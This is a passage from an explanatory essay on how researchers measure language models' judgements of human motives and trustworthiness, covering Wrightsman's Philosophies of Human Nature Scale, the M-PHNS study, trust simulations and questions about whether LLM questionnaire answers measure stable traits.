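Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found a related bias in three laboratory studies and a field study. People predicted that others would care more about pay and job security than they did themselves, and less about learning new things. In one comparison, participants predicted that others would rank pay first, but ranked it near the bottom themselves. If everyone in a group describes themselves and the others accurately, the average self-description should match the average description of others. Some participants may have understated their own interest in money, but Heath argues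 that the bias can be separated from a wish to look good.

Neither study measured how the German participants judged Dr Bauer, so neither shows how much to correct their ratings. Subtracting a point for human cynicism would be arbitrary. But the studies do give reason to doubt that the human average is neutral, so a model that is more charitable than people is not necessarily too charitable.

The benchmark also depends on which people the researchers ask. The smaller group rated the silent physician's self-interest at 3.80 and the larger group at 3.28. The five models in Wu and Dreher averaged 3.47 and 3.64 on the matching versions. They were 0.33 points more charitable than the first group but 0.36 points more cynical than the second, mainly because the two groups of people gave different ratings. The groups differed in age, recruitment and the wording of the story, and Brotzeller and colleagues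 had also reworded one of the three statements about self-interest, so the cause is unclear. The gaps for physicians who went to a newspaper are too large for a similar shift in human ratings to remove, but a gap of a third of a point is very weak evidence of how cynical or charitable a model is.

### Judging an explanation without knowing the truth

Researchers can find faults in a model's account of someone's motives without knowing the real ones. The most direct check is whether the account responds to relevant evidence and not to irrelevant details. For example, a grudge should make hostility a more likely motive, but the fact that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon should not. Gemma's ratings for hostility pass this test, although its free answers about duty changed a good deal in response to an irrelevant detail about an armchair.

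A rating already near the maximum has little room to rise. When Wu and Shi added a reminder of Dr Bauer's professional duty, the internal index for duty rose by 0.16 but the rating rose by only 0.08. They attribute the smaller change to this ceiling. A better test of such a model would be to add evidence against duty, such as a message in which Dr Bauer says that the fraud itself doesn't matter, and measure how far the rating falls.

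The right direction is easier to establish than the right amount. The researcher can ask the model how common each motive is and how often people with that motive would act as Dr Bauer did, then calculate the conclusion those answers imply, as in the example above. A large difference between that figure and the model's direct answer shows that its beliefs are inconsistent. The researcher needs to ask each question in a separate conversation, or the model may adjust one answer to match the others. A model can also pass with consistent but false beliefs, for example by assuming from the start that 95 per cent of physicians are greedy.

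The same calculation can show whether a model treats good and bad acts equally. Equal treatment requires the same standard of evidence for both, but the ratings can differ, because silence about a fraud may well be better evidence of self-interest than reporting it is. If a model with the beliefs in the example estimated that about 67 per cent of silent physicians were self-interested, an estimate of 45 per cent for those who reported the fraud would be too harsh on the good act, and 10 per cent would be too generous.

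People often ask different questions about good acts than about bad ones. PsyPost's *Sometimes doing a little good is viewed as worse than doing no good at all* describes research by Newman and Cain in which people thought a business was less moral if it improved its reputation by giving to charity than if it did so by advertising. Participants apparently compared the donor with a purer donor, but did not compare the advertiser with a business that gave to charity. The difference seemed to disappear when the researchers mentioned that the advertiser could have gained the same reputation by donating.

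A researcher can look for this habit by asking a model for the strongest selfish explanation of Dr Bauer's report and the strongest kind explanation of Dr Bauer's silence. Dr Bauer might have stayed silent to protect a friend or because the accusation seemed doubtful. A model that offers several selfish reasons for the report but can't think of a kind one for the silence is scrutinising the two choices unequally. In its free answers, Gemma gave every silent employee a selfish motive but rarely gave one to those who went outside the company, which suggests a different imbalance.

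A model's ratings of motive should include its uncertainty. The story about Dr Bauer contains very little evidence, yet between 45 and 71 per cent of each model's responses in Wu and Dreher gave the maximum rating for all three statements about duty. These ratings are ambiguous, because "strongly agree" could mean either a strong motive or a confident judgement about a weak one. It would be better to ask for the probability that each motive played a part, with "can't tell" as an option. A model that always chose "can't tell" would avoid mistakes but be useless, so the test should include some stories with plenty of evidence.

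Researchers could sometimes check these probabilities for real people by using closed legal cases in which private messages revealed why someone had acted. They would remove the messages from the file and ask a model how likely a hostile motive was. If the model is well calibrated, the messages should reveal hostility in about 30 of every 100 cases to which it gave a probability of 30 per cent. Such cases are unusual because people seldom write down their motives and even more rarely end up in court, so a model that did well on them could still misjudge more ordinary acts. Its training data might also include accounts of the better-known cases.

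## Questionnaires about human nature

A questionnaire is a much easier way to study a model's view of people than a new experiment or a search through court files. The researcher presents general statements about human nature, asks how strongly the model agrees with each, and adds up the answers. One such study concluded that language models distrust people. That seems to contradict GPT-4's overestimates of generosity in the dictator game and the good motives that models attribute to a whistleblower.

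### Wrightsman's scale

In 1956 the sociologist Morris Rosenberg published a five-item measure of people's faith in others, according to UBC Sauder's *Faith in People*, an entry in a catalogue of psychological scales. One item was a warning that people will take advantage of you if you don't watch yourself. In 1964 the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman published the Philosophies of Human Nature Scale, which had 84 statements in six groups of 14. He thought of a philosophy of human nature as a set of expectations about how people will behave, as UBC Sauder's *Philosophy of Human Nature* explains.

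A master's thesis by Anderson (1969), *Philosophy of Human Nature as a Function of Political Preference, Political Involvement*, reprints all the statements and quotes Wrightsman's definitions of the six dimensions:

- Trustworthiness is how moral, honest and reliable people are.
- Altruism is how unselfish they are and how sincerely they care about others.
- Independence is how well they keep to their convictions under pressure to conform.
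- Strength of will and rationality is how well they understand their own motives and control what happens to them.
- Complexity is how hard they are to understand.
- Variability is how much they differ from one another and how far they can change.

Respondents mark each statement from +3 (agree strongly) to −3 (disagree strongly), with no zero. The thesis doesn't label the statements by dimension, but they seem to rotate, so that every sixth one belongs to the same group. On that reading, trustworthiness and altruism each have seven favourable and seven unfavourable statements, and the score for either is

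sum of answers to favourable statements − sum of answers to unfavourable statements

The score on each dimension can range from −42 to +42. A respondent who disagrees slightly with everything gets −7 + 7 = 0, so a habit of disagreeing can't produce a distrustful score by itself. Researchers can also add the first four dimensions together for a "favorableness" score, which ranges from −168 to +168.

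Anderson gave the scale to 120 Republicans and Democrats in one county of Washington State, half of them students. They averaged about +5 for trustworthiness and −1 for altruism, both close to the middle of the range. The older adults scored about 8 points higher than the students on trustworthiness and 10 points higher on altruism. Anderson wondered whether the scale had picked up students' cynicism about people over 30. Nobody compared either group's answers with what people did, so the scores can't show which group was more accurate.

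### What the statements assert

The statements make several kinds of claim, sometimes within the same dimension. The table sorts eight of them, in shortened form.

| Statement | What it asserts | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would cheat on their income tax if they could | How often people act badly | Random tax audits |
| Most people would stop to help a driver whose car had broken down | How often people act well | A roadside count |
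| People are mostly honest for fear of getting caught | Why people act well | Removing the risk of detection, though guilt would remain |
| Most people inwardly dislike going out of their way to help | How people feel when they help | Very little |
| Almost everyone repays good faith with fairness | Whether partners will exploit you | Trust games |
| So many people exploit the unselfish that it is pathetic to see an unselfish person | Whether partners will exploit you, plus a value judgement | Trust games, for the first part only |
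| Most people have a lot of control over their lives | None of these | Not relevant to cynicism |
| My first impression of a person is usually right | None of these | Not relevant to cynicism |

Even the checkable statements need more detail before anyone can score them. "Most people" means more than half, but the statements rarely specify which people, or how much they stand to gain. The answers are also hard to convert into percentages. If two respondents both think that 60 per cent of people would cheat on their taxes, one might agree slightly that most people would, and the other might agree strongly.

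A model that knew everything about human behaviour would not get the highest possible score, because the accurate answer isn't always the trusting one. Across many trust games, roughly 75 per cent of partners shared the money. That is most people but not almost everyone, so a well-informed model might disagree with the statement about good faith and lose points for it. Another statement is that most people would lie if they could gain by it. Only about 30 per cent of people lied in the die game whose outcome the managers predicted, so in that case the accurate answer is also the trusting one.

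Adding up the answers hides which claims a model accepts. In this invented example, two models answer four statements that all count towards favourableness. Positive numbers mark answers favourable to people.

| Statement | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would cheat on their taxes | −3 | +3 |
| People are honest for fear of getting caught | +3 | −3 |
| Almost everyone repays good faith | −3 | +3 |
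| Most people control their own lives | +3 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Model D expects tax fraud and exploitation but attributes good motives to people who behave honestly. Model E expects good conduct but suspects the motives behind it. An auditor could test Model D's view of taxpayers, whereas Model E's view of honest people is much harder to test. The total score doesn't reveal that the two models disagree about both conduct and motives.

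The wider favourableness score can also mislead, because half of it comes from independence and strength of will, which mostly concern conformity, self-knowledge and luck. A model could score −84 out of a possible −168 without being cynical about people's morals, if it answered those 28 statements as unfavourably as possible and was neutral on average about honesty and kindness.

### The machine version

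*Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Wrightsman's scale for language models as the Machine-based Philosophies of Human Nature Scale (M-PHNS). It reports that current models show a "systemic lack of trust in humans" on the scale's six dimensions, and that more intelligent models trust people significantly less.

Whether a score shows a lack of trust depends on what it is compared with. A model that scored zero would be numerically neutral on the original scale and close to Anderson's respondents, though that sample is small and old. A model that scored well below both would be more distrustful than those respondents, but it would not necessarily be wrong, since they may themselves be too trusting or too suspicious.

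The link with intelligence is also hard to interpret. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers change the training text and the methods of human feedback between generations, so capability or either of these changes could have lowered the scores. More capable models might also have learned more information about how badly people behave, or they might be repeating the bleak remarks that people write about each other. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found the opposite pattern in humans, with cynics generally doing worse on cognitive tests, but neither correlation can show how much trust people deserve.

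Ni and colleagues also propose a way to raise the score, which they call mental loop learning. It uses constructed moral scenarios and virtual interactions to keep adjusting the model's "value system". In their experiments, this increased trust in humans significantly more than instructions or a persona did. They describe the change as an improvement in the model's attitude.

More trust improves a model's forecasts only if they were too pessimistic to begin with. Suppose 25 per cent of partners in a trust game keep the money and a model predicts 60 per cent, which is 35 points too high. Training then raises the model's questionnaire score. If its forecast falls to 25 per cent, the training has corrected the error. If the forecast falls to 5 per cent, it is now 20 points too low, and if it stays at 60 per cent, only the model's descriptions of people have become more favourable. The questionnaire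 score could rise by the same amount in all three cases.

General opinions and specific forecasts may change separately. Lee and colleagues' participants stayed just as cynical in general after learning how few accounts post toxic comments, and a model's general opinions could easily change while its forecasts stayed the same. If a model already expects people to be more generous than they are, as GPT-4 did in the dictator game, increasing its trust could make its forecasts worse.

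A researcher could collect a model's forecasts for a fixed set of situations, including some in which most people behave badly, before and after mental loop learning. The model would have learned something about people if it raised only the estimates that were too low, but it would have acquired a bias if it became more optimistic about every situation.

### Trust in a described person

Other researchers measure trust by describing a particular person to a model. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to evaluate a senior manager, choose the size of a loan or a donation, or decide how long to join a trip with an instructor or leave a child with a babysitter. The researchers varied whether the person seemed competent, benevolent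 and honest, and the person's age, gender and religion. They then asked 1,000 human participants the same questions about one description each.

The models reacted more strongly to the descriptions than people did. A description that signalled the manager's high competence raised the models' competence ratings by an average of 3.58 points, compared with 1.57 points among people. The models' ratings of different traits were also less closely correlated. People who rated the manager as benevolent usually rated the manager as honest too (a correlation of 0.72), while the models' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. In the loan scenario, most of the models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman.

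These results show how a model responds to evidence about someone. Lerman and Dover draw on a theory that separates this from a person's general tendency to trust others. In an invented example, one model lends $10,000 to applicants who seem dishonest and $30,000 to those who seem honest, while another lends $40,000 and $60,000. Both lend $20,000 more to applicants who seem honest, so comparing the two groups of applicants would not reveal that the second model is much more willing to lend.

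Even the average loan would be a poor measure of the model's view of people. The researchers chose how many applicants would seem dishonest, so the average partly reflects their design. It also depends on the value the model assigns to a loan and the risk it treats as acceptable for its user. The applicants are fictional, so nobody can count how many would have repaid.

### Whether the answers measure anything stable

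A model always produces some answer to a questionnaire, so a score alone doesn't show that the questionnaire measured a trait. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, explain that a valid score requires the trait to exist and to cause the answers. Researchers look for signs of this in people by checking whether answers to related statements rise and fall together.

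Peereboom and colleagues compared the answers of 365 people with those of three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two personality questionnaires. On the first, people's answers grouped roughly as the theory predicts, but GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's didn't. On the second, which covers dark traits such as cruelty, those two models' answers had too little shared structure for the analysis. The third version gave the same answer to some items every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers at all. A researcher who looked only at average scores would have missed these problems.

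Those models are now old, but consistency alone doesn't solve the problem in newer ones. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five very consistent scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings averaged only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

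Contreras asked models about the same tendencies through direct statements and through short scenarios, and the two methods produced unrelated rankings of the models. A ranking of models by their trust in people could depend just as much on how the questions are asked, although Contreras didn't test this.

More specific questions can predict behaviour better, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about broad personality traits and about their attitudes and intentions for particular tasks, then gave them the tasks. When the questions and task were in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty about the model's own confidence, 0.47 for giving in to social pressure and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. The best correlations for broad traits were about 0.07. Broad traits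 also predict specific acts poorly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20.

Starting a new conversation for the task removed much of this link. It remained for honesty and implicit bias but largely disappeared for giving in to pressure. Some of the original agreement therefore arose because the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation. If a researcher presents Wrightsman's statements and then asks for forecasts in the same conversation, the forecasts may follow the questionnaire answers for the same reason.

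Evidence on values and political attitudes is also mixed. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), eight open models answered related questionnaire items consistently, but the consistency disappeared when researchers measured which replies the models were likely to give to everyday queries. *AuAu* (2026) found that only some scales of authoritarian attitudes gave reliable scores in models. Scores on tests that used concrete contexts correlated at about 0.56 with authoritarian responses in realistic use, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.05 to 0.86.

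Most of this research compares a model's descriptions of itself with its behavior. Wrightsman's statements are about other people, so they shouldn't be checked against the model's own behavior. A valid M-PHNS score should predict the model's forecasts of how people will behave. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does, so the poor results for self-descriptions give reason to doubt M-PHNS but don't refute it.

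### How a distrustful score fits with charitable forecasts

The three results that seem to conflict came from different tests.

| Result | What researchers asked | Models | What they compared the answers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust on M-PHNS | General attitudes to human nature | Models available by April 2025 | The scale's own scores |
| Too much generosity in the dictator game | How many of 1,000 people would make each choice | GPT-4, in 2023 | Choices that people had made |
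| Charitable ratings of a whistleblower | How strongly several motives applied to one physician | Several models, some from 2026 | Ratings by German participants |

The same estimate can lower a model's trust score on a questionnaire and still be too charitable as a forecast. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would do a certain favour for a stranger, and a model estimates that 42 per cent would. Its forecast is 12 points too charitable. But if a questionnaire states that most people would do the favour, the model disagrees because its estimate is below half, and its trust score falls.

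The motive ratings are compatible with a low opinion of people for another reason. Each one is about a person who has just acted, and a good act is evidence about whoever did it. Like the rater in the earlier Bayes' rule example, a model can have a fairly low opinion of physicians in general and a higher opinion of those who report a fraud.

The models may also differ in their views of people. The questionnaire and the dictator game might give different results with the Claude models of 2026, whose motive ratings were charitable.

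No study has tested these explanations directly, because none has given the same models all three tasks. The indirect evidence is strongest for the choice of comparison. Whether Wu and Dreher's models looked charitable about the silent physician depended on which group of people they were compared with. Contreras's unrelated rankings support the idea that the form of a question matters, but only for models' descriptions of themselves.

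A direct test could put every question to the same set of models, each in a new conversation. The researcher would present Wrightsman's statements, then reword the checkable ones as requests for a percentage, and add the dictator-game instructions and the whistleblower story. If a model agreed that most people would cheat on their taxes but then predicted that 10 per cent would, much of its apparent distrust would come from the statement's general wording. If it predicted 60 per cent and still overestimated the generosity of dictators, it would be pessimistic about taxpayers but too optimistic about people who divide small sums with strangers, and only tax records could show whether the pessimism was wrong.
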